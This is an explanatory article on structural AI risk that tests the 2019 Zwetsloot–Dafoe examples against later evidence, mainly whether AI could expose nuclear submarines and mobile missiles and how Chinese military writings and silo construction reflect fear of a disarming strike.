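# How the first examples of structural AI risk have fared since 2019

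## The 2019 article and the examples it gave

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), structural risk is harm that arises because a technology changes the incentives people face, or because existing incentives push people to use it dangerously. The term became common in AI governance, the field that studies the laws, norms and institutions around AI, through a short article on the security and law website Lawfare. In that article, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that AI could do serious damage even if nobody abused it and every system worked as its makers intended. At the time, Remco Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford.

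The article came out on 11 February 2019. Its examples ranged from nuclear war to loss of privacy, and most described things that had not happened yet. By December 2026, there had been almost eight years for them to happen or begin.

### Misuse, accident and what comes before them

In 2019, writers on AI commonly divided its dangers into misuse risk and accident risk. Misuse risk is harm from someone using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. A common example was faking videos to disrupt politics. Accident risk is harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers or users did not intend, such as a self-driving car misreading the road and hitting something.

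Zwetsloot and Dafoe found both ideas useful and wanted to keep them, but objected that each tends to draw attention only to the last step in a causal chain, the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. People then overlook what made that step likely, and their remedies concentrate on it too, with ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits.

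Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated structural risk with the outbreak of the First World War in 1914. On one prominent reading, Europe's armies depended on railway schedules so tightly interlocked that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Waiting was dangerous, so even a government with purely defensive aims had reason to move early. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added that historians and political scientists still argue over how much the railways mattered, so the case is an example of the kind of effect they meant but doesn't prove that it occurred.

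The 2019 article also compared structural risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Denying a terrorist access to a weapon, or making a hasty engineer more careful, lowers the chance of harm a good deal. But in many other situations, according to the article, the level of risk would "basically be left unchanged" if one agent behaved differently, because everyone else would still face the same pressures. This can serve as a replacement test: would the risk stay about the same if one decision maker had acted differently, or if someone else had held the post?

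Competition is usually the reason a technology would spread even if one group held back. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global problems, Dafoe said that when one group gains an advantage from something, the others must adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. One group's restraint therefore affects who comes out ahead more than whether the technology spreads.

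The word "basically" in the test is a matter of degree, and replacing a head of state is a larger change than replacing a programmer. Answering yes also does not clear anyone of blame, since even a fully replaceable person may have known better.

### How AI could change incentives

Zwetsloot and Dafoe considered how AI affects the structures around it and how those structures affect AI. On the first, they asked whether AI could put pressure on decision makers, even competent and well-intentioned ones, to make harmful or risky choices. They gave five examples.

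The article's most fully developed example concerns nuclear weapons. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines and mobile missiles provide that ability largely because an enemy cannot find them all. By improving how data is collected and processed, AI might let some states track these forces, and the command systems behind them, closely enough to destroy them. A state that feared such a disarming strike would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war even if no autonomous weapons were used in the fighting.

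The article's cyber example is similar. Many analysts worried that AI would strengthen attackers more than defenders. That would worsen what scholars call the cybersecurity dilemma, in which states feel pressure to break into each other's networks for defence, but the other side sees this as preparation for attack. A larger advantage for attackers would give states more reason to break in early, and a crisis could then escalate faster.

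The remaining three examples are social and economic, and each got no more than a clause. AI might lead to monopolistic markets if it brings increasing returns to scale, which favour big companies. It might displace labour by making capital a more attractive substitute for workers. It might erode privacy by making data easier to collect, distribute and turn into money. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allowed that malice could play a part in some of these outcomes, such as privacy erosion and crisis escalation, but argued that the harm does not depend on it.

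### How incentives could shape AI

On how structure affects AI, Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked whether existing institutions and rivalries cause harms that look at first like simple accidents or misuse. They cited a real case from early 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed a woman after engineers, under career and market pressure, had switched off its emergency braking. They conceded that more engineers, or more capable ones, might have helped, but the pressure would have remained. Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can change such pressure through rules and liability, but there is no authority above competing countries to do the same.

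The article's other example, the use of autonomy in weapons, illustrates how a military can understand a danger and still accept it. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, knew that AI systems carry a serious risk of accidents. He nevertheless expected that the United States might turn to autonomous weapons if its adversaries did so first and gained an edge by operating "at machine speed".

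The article hedged its examples. Of the nuclear case it said, "It remains to be seen how plausible this scenario really is". The economic examples are all conditional, and the article called the impact of technological change very hard to predict. Its purpose was to widen the range of questions that policymakers asked, and to bring in social scientists and historians to help answer them. It gave no date or probability for any of the harms, and did not indicate how large each might be. Because it set no dates, a harm that had still not appeared by 2026 does not by itself refute the examples.

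### Two examples from Dafoe's research agenda

The risks of an AI race between states and of strengthened authoritarian rule come from Dafoe (2018), not the 2019 article. Dafoe's *AI Governance* is a research agenda of about fifty pages that deliberately concentrated on extreme risks. Its abstract lists "reinforced totalitarianism" and an AI race that sacrifices safety and other values, alongside labour displacement, an oligopolistic world market and strategic instability.

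Dafoe defined a technology race as a situation in which there are large gains from being ahead of the others. Competitors then have strong reasons to give up safety, transparency or democratic accountability for a better chance at the lead, and to release powerful systems with less caution than they would otherwise choose. Dafoe thought the "mere perception" of military or economic potential could be enough to set off a massively funded race. In the agenda, Dafoe also judged that China and the West had a relatively cooperative relationship in 2018 compared with the parties to other arms races, which is a useful baseline.

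The argument about authoritarian rule is that cheap surveillance, profiling of individuals and mapping of social networks would let a willing state monitor and disrupt the groups working against it. Autonomous weapons would also let a dictator repress people without the consent of officers and soldiers, whose reluctance has historically been one check on leaders. Dafoe thought AI might also help citizens organise or hold officials to account, and that cryptography might ease the usual trade-off between security and privacy. This example fits the structural label least well, because a ruler who uses AI against political opponents is misusing it in the ordinary sense. The structural part is that AI changes what every ruler can do and what restrains them.

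The agenda was blunter about markets and work than the later article. Dafoe wrote that AI *will* displace middle-class jobs, and that there was already in effect one search engine, one social network and one online marketplace. Dafoe attributed this concentration to high fixed costs, low costs for each additional user, and a loop in which better AI attracts customers, whose data improve the AI. The agenda quoted some probabilities for when AI would outperform humans at all tasks, but none for the race or the totalitarian turn. The median researcher in a survey put the chance of such AI at about 10% within a decade and 25% within two, figures that Dafoe warned were not especially reliable.

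Dafoe's later *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, described cutting corners on safety in a high-stakes race as a "structural risk" and cited the Lawfare article for the term. It also adopted the phrase "flash war" for rapid, unintended escalation between automated military systems, by analogy with the stock market's flash crash of 2010. This gives the military autonomy example a concrete harm to look for.

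### A perspective or a class of risks

Readers soon used "structural risk" as the name for a third category alongside misuse and accident. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, published in November 2019, already treats systemic risks as a separate category of risks that don't stem from accidents or malicious use and that nobody can trace to individual actions.

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone tried to prevent this by treating structure primarily as a perspective, a way of examining how incentives contribute to a risk, whatever else contributes to it. The Uber crash can be an accident with structural causes, and the spread of language models that propagandists then exploit can be misuse with structural causes. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, because any risk can be examined this way, but one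 can ask how much incentives matter to a particular risk and how far changing them would reduce it. They did keep the two directions as overlapping groups, with the plainer names "AI risks with structural causes" and "'non-AI' risks partly caused by AI".

The advice has had mixed success. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, called structural risks a distinct category but also observed that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, which is hard to reconcile with their being distinct. The same tension appears in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Dafoe co-wrote after joining the company. In it, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) listed four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment (an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intent), mistakes, and structural risks. They said that the areas overlap and are "not a categorization".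 Yet they treated structural risks as a class when they excluded them from the paper's scope, on the ground that such risks often need new norms or institutions and are hard for a developer to address.

Their definition is close to the replacement test. Structural harms come from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented them. A diagram in the same paper glosses this as harm where "no single agent is at fault", which is a different and stronger claim. Whether a harm would have happened anyway and whether somebody deserves blame for it are separate questions, and the 2019 article made a claim only about the former. (The older half of the scheme has its critics as well: Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected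 that "accident" makes an obvious, neglected danger sound unforeseeable.)

Treating structural risk as a class also invites a single verdict on all of it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools built for AI agents, describes the structural risks of such agents as "mostly theoretical" and not yet materialised. That may be fair for its subject, the large-scale use of agents as imperfect substitutes for human operators, but it doesn't show whether the risks involving submarines or hiring have materialised. If Clarke and Whittlestone are right, as they seem to be on this point, no single verdict covers every structural risk, and the examples need checking one at a time.

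### Three steps to check

Each example links a capability to an incentive, and the incentive to a harm. AI has to be able to do what the example supposes, and that ability has to change what decision makers believe or do. The harm then has to follow from the changed incentive, not from something else that happened in the same years, such as a recession or a war with older causes.

The links need to be considered separately because one can be present without another. A government may fear that its submarines are exposed when they are not, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe attributed the danger to the fear. A capability may also exist for years without changing anyone's behavior. The order of the links also varies. The capability comes first when AI changes incentives, but when existing rivalry shapes AI, the pressure may be far older than the system. In that case, the question about capability is whether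 the system is useful enough to deploy and dangerous enough to need safeguards.

The table restates the nine examples as claims that evidence could support or count against. Its wording is more definite than anything their authors wrote in 2018 or 2019.

| Example | Direction | Capability | Incentive | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure nuclear forces | AI changes incentives | AI lets a state find and track enough of a rival's submarines, mobile missiles and command centres to destroy its ability to retaliate | Leaders fear a disarming strike and change their forces or plans | A state escalates first in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons |
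| Cyber conflict | AI changes incentives | AI helps attackers more than defenders | States break into rivals' networks earlier or more often | Intrusions start a crisis between states or make one worse |
| Monopoly | AI changes incentives | AI gives larger companies increasing returns to scale | Customers and investors move to the largest companies, and rivals give up | A few companies gain lasting power over prices or access |
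| Job losses | AI changes incentives | AI does paid work more cheaply than people | Employers buy AI where they would have hired or kept staff | Workers lose jobs or income and do not find equivalent work |
| Lost privacy | AI changes incentives | AI makes personal data easier to collect, combine and sell | Companies and governments gather more of it because it pays better | People lose control over information about themselves |
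| Safety sacrificed to competition (the Uber crash) | Incentives shape AI | A system works well enough to deploy but is dangerous without safeguards | Developers weaken or skip safeguards for fear of falling behind | People suffer injuries that the safeguards would have prevented |
| Military autonomy | Incentives shape AI | Automated systems act faster than human operators and sometimes err | Armed forces delegate decisions because rivals do, or might | A system attacks in error, or a flash war breaks out |
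| AI race between states | Incentives shape AI | A lead in AI brings large military or economic gains | Governments treat AI as a contest and accept less caution | A developer releases a dangerous system that it would otherwise have held back |
| Stronger authoritarian rule | AI changes incentives | AI identifies and tracks opponents cheaply | Rulers rely on it, and opponents stop organising | Autocracies repress more and last longer, or democracies slide towards autocracy |

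The examples depend on very different levels of AI capability. A few surviving submarines may be enough to deter a nuclear attack, so AI that helps find them would matter little until it could find nearly all of them. But AI that takes over only a tenth of an occupation's tasks could already change whom an employer hires.

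## Technical studies of whether AI can expose submarines and mobile missiles

A disarming strike is hard because the attacker must, within minutes, find and sink the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, hit the missile trucks that Russia and China can disperse along their roads, and destroy the missiles in underground silos. It also helps to cut the links through which leaders would order retaliation and to shoot down any missiles the victim still launches. AI could help with all of these tasks, but much more with some than with others.

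An attacker knows where missile silos are but has to land a warhead almost on top of each one, which depends mainly on missile accuracy. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American scholars of nuclear strategy, found in 2017 that modern missiles are much more accurate than those of the Cold War. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) draws on their work and argues that still better guidance would allow very small warheads. A first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and leaders might be less reluctant to order one.

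Command links are harder to judge. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed them in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The US nuclear command network consists of more than 150 systems. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit, so knowing their location doesn't help an attacker much. Winter-Levy thought hacking was the most plausible way for AI to matter here, and that it might at least give an attacker more time. But nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real network without seeming to start a war. Cutting off contact with the capital doesn't rule out retaliation either, since British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire.

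AI could help missile defences predict where warheads are heading and tell them apart from decoys. But the software would need reliable data on the enemy's decoys, which the enemy has good reason to hide or falsify. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* puts the current US stock at 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. If each targeted a different warhead, they would stop about 24. According to Winter-Levy, a single missile submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

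### How submarines stay hidden

Submarines and mobile launchers depend on concealment, so better detection threatens them most directly. Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals, so navies hunt submarines mostly by sound. Passive sonar picks up the noise a submarine makes. Active sonar, which sends out a pulse and detects the echo, works even against a silent submarine, but the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the submarine.

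Any algorithm that searches for submarines with passive sensors must classify each faint sound as a submarine or background noise from the sea. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explained how false alarms limit this process. Searching a large area involves thousands or millions of such decisions an hour, and real submarines are rare. At a million decisions an hour, an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce ten false alarms an hour. Operators therefore have to make the software less sensitive, which causes it to miss weak signals. Longer strings of underwater microphones and longer listening times help, but the ocean distorts sound over distance and time, which limits the benefit of both.

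Submarines have grown quieter and the oceans noisier. Stefanick judged that passive detection ranges are shrinking despite better signal processing. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, which suggests that these boats are hard to hear even at close range.

Some countries' missile submarines are easier to find than others. American ones have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese ones patrol closer to home, in defended waters known as bastions, partly because US attack submarines can detect them more easily. During the Cold War, the United States tracked much of the Soviet missile submarine fleet without modern AI, and no disarming strike followed. Pimpale quotes an American commander from the mid-1980s who recalled being able to "do a body count" of Soviet submarines in the Pacific.

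Stefanick expected new technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them. A navy can install and maintain sensors far more easily in its own waters than off a distant rival's coast, and it can use them to detect attack submarines hunting its missile submarines. Stefanick therefore thought missile submarines would probably remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

### What Sanchez found

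For roughly a decade, a growing number of analysts have suggested that new technology will make the oceans "transparent". *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026), an article in the journal *International Security*, assesses the technologies they cite most often: quantum sensors, advanced acoustic sensors, space-based sensors, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and AI. Eli Sanchez, who studies submarine vulnerability at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses order-of-magnitude estimates to assess how well these technologies could detect nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines.

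Sanchez concluded that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors would add little because they don't address what limits detection now. A more sensitive microphone, for example, also picks up more of the sea's own noise. Magnetic sensors detect the disturbance that a submarine's steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, but this disturbance fades with the cube of distance, so detecting a submarine ten times farther away requires a thousand times the sensitivity. Pimpale mentions a superconducting detector that China developed in 2017, with a range of about 6 km. That could help to locate a submarine more precisely when its rough position is already known, but it is very short for searching an ocean.

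Satellites and lidar could in principle search much larger areas, but Sanchez found that they would need advances far beyond what looks plausible in the foreseeable future. Satellite radar can sometimes detect a submarine's effects on the sea surface, but Stefanick knew of no evidence that it could reliably find submarines moving slowly at great depth.

The only approach Sanchez found that could improve detection was applying AI to passive sonar. The main difficulty in detection is picking out a submarine's faint sound from background noise, and AI can help with this using sound that existing sensors already record. Sanchez nevertheless called the gain evolutionary rather than revolutionary, because algorithms in the open literature have shown only incremental improvements, and considered a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

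The estimate of what AI can do calls for some caution because it rests on unclassified research, and navies have good reason to keep their best results secret. Sanchez's conclusion is about fleets that are survivable today, so it is less reassuring for a country whose submarines a rival can already follow.

### A sonar example

A little arithmetic shows how a real improvement can still fall well short of exposing a fleet. Suppose AI processing improves passive sonar by 3 decibels (dB), so that it can detect a sound half as strong as before. The figure is only an illustration. Assume also that sound spreads out equally in all directions, which physicists call spherical spreading, so that its intensity falls with the square of distance. If the old detection range was R, the new one is

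R × 10^(3/20) ≈ 1.41 R

and the area that each sensor covers doubles. Now take a starting range of 10 km and an ocean area of 30 million square kilometres.

| Processing gain | Detection range | Area per sensor | Sensors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 km | 314 km² | about 95,000 |
| 3 dB | 14.1 km | 627 km² | about 48,000 |
| 10 dB | 31.6 km | 3,140 km² | about 9,500 |
| 20 dB | 100 km | 31,400 km² | about 950 |

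Halving the number of sensors would save a lot of money, but a country would still have to build, power and connect 48,000 of them, some in waters where the other side can sabotage them. Making a submarine 3 dB quieter would cancel the gain. Getting below 1,000 sensors would require a hundredfold gain, or about 20 dB.

The calculation favors the searcher in most respects. It assumes that every sensor detects everything within its range, and it ignores the overlap that circles need to cover an area, which alone adds about a fifth to the total. The assumption about how sound spreads is less favorable, because where layers of water trap sound so that it spreads mainly sideways, 3 dB would double the range and reduce the number of sensors to about 24,000.

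An attacker would also need to find every submarine, not just most of them. Suppose six are at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the probability of finding all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. To have a 95% chance of finding all six, the attacker would need about a 99.1% chance of finding each. The chances may not be independent, since a single breakthrough could expose several submarines, or a software flaw could hide them. But even if they were perfectly correlated, the chance of finding all six would be at most 90%. The attacker would also have to track all six at once until its weapons arrived.

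Experts disagree about the value of destroying most, but not all, of a rival's weapons. As Winter-Levy described the debate, most academic theorists think that destroying 90% achieves little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US government policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. They also think that even a partial ability to disarm a rival makes threats more credible. If they are right, AI could matter politically well before it made a complete disarming strike possible.

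### Drones and the limits of communication

Underwater drones could replace some fixed sensors, since they can move and follow what they find. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), a report by Bruce Jones and David Victor, found that the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent for now. The report challenged the idea of AI-driven "kill webs", in which many connected devices find and attack targets together. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), an online news digest, Jones and Victor concluded that stealth, not connectivity, would determine who has the advantage under water.

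Jones gave some of the reasons in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026). Physics limits an underwater drone's range, speed and long-distance communication. Just crossing the Atlantic or Pacific takes up much of its space, energy and computing power. Better AI can make a drone less dependent on its operators, but the drone would still have to report a submarine's position in time for an attack. Mackenzie Eaglen, a defence analyst O'Connor also interviewed, was less sceptical and expected growing drone fleets to make the seabed more transparent over time.

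Announcements of breakthroughs have so far offered little evidence against these limits. In September 2025, Chinese researchers described an AI system that could supposedly cut a submarine's chance of escaping detection to 5%. The figure came from simulations, according to Army Recognition's *China Claims Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough Threatening the Stealth of US Nuclear Submarines*, and a simulation tests a system only against the noise and evasive tactics its designers include. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) suggested that the claim might be best understood in the context of psychological warfare.

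### Mobile missiles

The case that AI can expose mobile missiles is much stronger than the case for submarines, because radar and cameras both work on land. Synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a satellite's path into a detailed image, works at night and through cloud. Commercial satellites already offer resolutions down to 25 cm, and Pimpale thinks either the United States or China could have a satellite constellation providing continuous radar coverage by 2030. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of such a constellation in 2028.

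So many images would overwhelm human analysts, but AI is good at the kind of pattern recognition needed to sort them. Winter-Levy described this application as in many ways proven. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so pictures for training the software are plentiful.

The software doesn't need to give an exact position either, because in most unclassified models the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be with nuclear warheads. A truck that can move in any direction at 50 km/h could be anywhere within about 1,960 square kilometres half an hour after a satellite last saw it. After five minutes, the area is only about 55 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would shrink both figures, but more frequent images and faster analysis would still greatly reduce the number of warheads needed.

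Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that better sensors, large-scale data analysis and underwater drones were making even submarines easier to find, though Pimpale notes that they didn't analyse those technologies in depth. Their argument is easier to accept for mobile missiles, because sensors work much better on land. Russia and China also keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, where a surprise attack could hit them, so tracking becomes critical only once a country has raised its alert and sent its launchers out.

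The defender has cheap ways to respond, however. Lalwani described several from a paper by Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear policy researcher. A country can hang netting over roads or build decoys that look and move like launchers, and in a crisis it could attack the satellites. It can also dig tunnels or drive its launchers faster. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Having more launchers also helps the defender. If an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 dispersed launchers, it would destroy them all only 37% of the time.

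AI therefore probably makes mobile missiles more vulnerable to attack, especially if a country has few of them or is slow to adapt. But Russia and China also have missile submarines, and an attacker would have to destroy a country's submarines and mobile missiles at the same time.

### The argument from faster research

The studies so far mostly consider how AI could get more out of sensors like today's. AI could also speed up research itself, in which case forecasts based on past progress would underestimate how fast sensing improves. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, asked readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Navies would then face a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had made its first deployment.

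Pruet and colleagues suggested that submarines might be detected using superconductors, which make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors. AI is helping researchers look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make such detectors more practical to use at sea, though the paper reported no confirmed breakthrough. The tenfold speed-up is a thought experiment, and Pruet and colleagues did not predict dates. They pointed out that confident long-range forecasts are weak because military planners currently assume that science will move at its historical pace, and nobody yet has a sound way to project how much AI will change that pace.

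Pimpale argues more specifically that disarming strikes have been out of reach because they are too expensive, not because they are physically impossible. If an interceptor costs \$10 million and the missile it stops costs \$1 million, an attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. But by the mid-2030s AI might do most of the design, testing and paperwork that make military hardware expensive. If a country with a large lead in AI could build interceptors for \$100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost \$1 million, missile defence would become cheaper than attack.

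That country could then afford radar and lidar satellites to search the oceans, drones to follow the submarines they found, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop the missiles that survived. No single system would need to be perfect. In peacetime, the attacker would have to search only for the few submarines on patrol, because everything else would be at a known location. Pimpale estimates that a leader in AI could locate submarines well enough within two to four years, before a rival could build a new class of submarine, which would take at least five to seven years even with very advanced AI doing most of the design work.

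Pimpale agrees with Sanchez that better sonar would not be enough on its own. They disagree mainly about satellites, but even the satellites Pimpale describes could miss some submarines. Lidar might detect submarines down to 200 metres, which is within their normal operating depths, but only in clear weather. Radar works in any weather but detects wakes, which are faintest when a submarine is deep and slow. A deep, slow submarine under cloud could therefore escape both, and neither works through sea ice.

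The tenfold saving is also hard to derive from Pimpale's evidence. At Rocket Lab and Firefly, two American launch companies, research and development accounts for 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales for 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% is the cost of making and delivering the product. If AI eliminated the first two, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they were. A tenfold cut would require production costs to fall by about 70–80% as well. Pimpale expects large savings there too, noting that a satellite's star tracker can cost over \$100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. But Pimpale admits that manufacturing know-how is often unwritten and poorly suited to automation.

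Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that very fast AI progress could change their conclusions. In their view, the outcome depends on whether AI produces military advantages faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, those states are vulnerable for a time. Something like this happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter.

Their main answer is that some obstacles would remain even if the technical ones were overcome. Armed forces take years to test new systems and change their plans, and they would have to prepare thousands of steps without alarming the other side. A president would then have to believe that an AI system had found every weapon, with no way to test it, and risk the country's cities on that belief. The United States was the only nuclear power for several years after 1945 and did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because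 its leaders doubted that the public would tolerate an attack.

This is a good answer to the megaprojects that Pimpale describes, because rivals would probably notice vast new satellite constellations and start on countermeasures. Pimpale suggests disguising them, for instance by secretly adding radar to communications satellites, but concedes that the disguise might be discovered. The answer is weaker against a sudden improvement in software. As Winter-Levy acknowledged, a country that became much better at analysing intelligence it already collected might show no sign of it. China, which already worries about US targeting of its nuclear forces, could only guess whether that had happened.

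In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) doubted that even very advanced AI could easily find submarines, because churning seawater carries so little usable information. But they warned that states that feared being disarmed might let more people order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that retaliate automatically. Such measures might make an arsenal harder to disarm but easier to fire by mistake.

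## What military writings and force changes show about fear of a disarming strike

A government that wrongly believes an enemy can find its missiles may still disperse its launchers, build more of them, or plan to fire before the enemy's warheads arrive. So AI could make nuclear war more likely by frightening the people who control the weapons, even if missile submarines stay hidden for decades, as most of the technical studies suggest.

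In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed by 1961 that the United States was ahead, but the supposed "missile gap" had already helped justify a large American build-up. Outsiders can look for fear of a disarming strike in what military researchers write and what armed forces build, and there is plenty of both to examine in China.

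### What Chinese researchers write

On 23 November 2026 the *New York Times* published a review by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent, of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Buckley's finding that Chinese military researchers worry AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, leaving too few to hit back. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing expects AI to make it much harder for the missiles to survive. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought the American lead in advanced chips added to the worry.

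Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, the Chinese military's top research institute, forecast that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

A faster decision would give a mobile launcher less time to move. If the launcher drives at 50 km/h and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, an attacker who takes 15 to 30 minutes to decide would have to bombard about 4,400 to 7,900 square kilometres. An attacker who decides in 90 seconds would have to bombard about 2,200. Faster decisions can't shrink the area below a certain minimum, because the launcher can keep moving while the missile is in flight. A president planning a surprise attack could also decide days ahead, so speed would matter more for updating targets or responding to a warning.

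More than 100 studies are good evidence that the fear is common among people whose job is to think about nuclear forces, but weaker evidence that Xi Jinping and the few commanders who would carry out a launch order share it. Researchers may exaggerate a threat to win money for their programmes, or repeat what American analysts have published, and censors influence what gets published. Studies about AI also can't show how AI ranks among the leadership's worries.

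The researchers may be wrong about American capabilities too, though a mistaken fear can still change policy. In an earlier report, CSET, a technology research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese experts had overestimated US military AI, at times because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. The report compared their concern to the missile gap. Such mistakes are easy to make because, as Bresnick (2024) noted in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, it is difficult to establish where either military stands on AI.

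*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024 to study its ambitions for AI in command, surveillance and targeting. A military that expects AI to find targets for it has reason to think that AI can do the same for its enemy. But the requests concern what China wants AI to do for its own forces, so they don't show that it fears for its nuclear missiles.

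### What China has built

China's nuclear forces have grown quickly. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads, whereas the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s in 2020. Since March 2020, China has been building 320 silos in three fields in its northern deserts for solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch quickly. Another 30 new silos elsewhere are for older liquid-fuel designs. Together, the new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based long-range missiles.

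Silos are an odd choice for a state that fears its missiles will be found. Organisations outside government, including a nonprofit research group called the Federation of American Scientists, revealed the three fields to the public in 2021. In two of the fields, the silos sit about three kilometres apart in a nearly regular triangular grid, so an attacker would need little help from AI to locate them.

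The silos are valuable because there are so many of them. Aiming two warheads at each of 350 silos would take 700 warheads, nearly 40% of the roughly 1,800 that the United States has deployed. A government that feared losing its mobile launchers might want the silos as a backup, whatever technology the enemy used to track the launchers.

It is less clear how many silos hold missiles. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. They also think China stores nearly all its warheads separately from its launchers, which would slow its response to a surprise attack.

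China also tested a sea-based missile on 6 July 2026, when one of its submarines fired it more than 7,200 km into the Pacific. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was a JL-2 in its first full-range test. The JL-2 can't reach the continental United States from waters near China, and the Pentagon thinks China has already replaced it on its submarines with a longer-range missile. The test is therefore weak evidence of any recent change in strategy.

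More worryingly, China may adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors detect an incoming attack, before the enemy's warheads land. This would protect missiles in silos, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war. The Pentagon thinks China intends to move this way. It points to the new silos, the early-warning satellites, which probably numbered five by early 2025, and exercises in which troops practise such launches. In one drill in November 2021, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander ordered a launch on the spot instead of the usual evacuation, though it is unclear from the Chinese account whether the missiles were nuclear.

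Kristensen and colleagues consider this evidence inconclusive, because the same equipment and training would also help China disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis without launching on warning. China still says it will never use nuclear weapons first, and describes its normal alert level as moderate. Xi has also removed several leaders of the missile force, and US intelligence found in 2024 that corruption had left some silos with faulty lids, so he may be reluctant to hand it warheads in peacetime. China is acquiring much of what launch on warning requires, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it has adopted the policy.

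The build-up could even make a crisis safer in one respect. Kristensen and colleagues point out that leaders with more weapons may worry less about losing them and be less likely to overreact.

### How much of this AI explains

Kristensen and colleagues doubt that any single cause explains the silos. They suggest that China wanted to protect its forces from a first strike, overcome missile defences, rely less on mobile launchers, and respond to improvements in the American, Russian and Indian arsenals. National prestige probably mattered too. They don't list AI as a motive, although fear of a first strike could include fear of one aided by AI.

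The order of events suggests that AI was at most a minor cause of the original decision. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, Chinese experts have long feared that conventional weapons could threaten China's nuclear forces. Zhang Yan, a scholar at China's National Defense University, wrote in March 2018 that long-range precision weapons could pose this threat. A year later, another Chinese analyst warned that the United States was getting better at detecting, tracking and attacking missiles. AI adds to this older threat by making the same weapons more effective.

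Construction of the silo fields began in March 2020, and the planning must have started earlier. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 400 warheads by 2022, so about half of the growth since 2020 came before the recent surge in AI. The recent studies that Buckley reviewed can't have caused decisions that leaders made years earlier. Chinese planners may still have considered AI, since Lieber and Press had published their warning in 2017.

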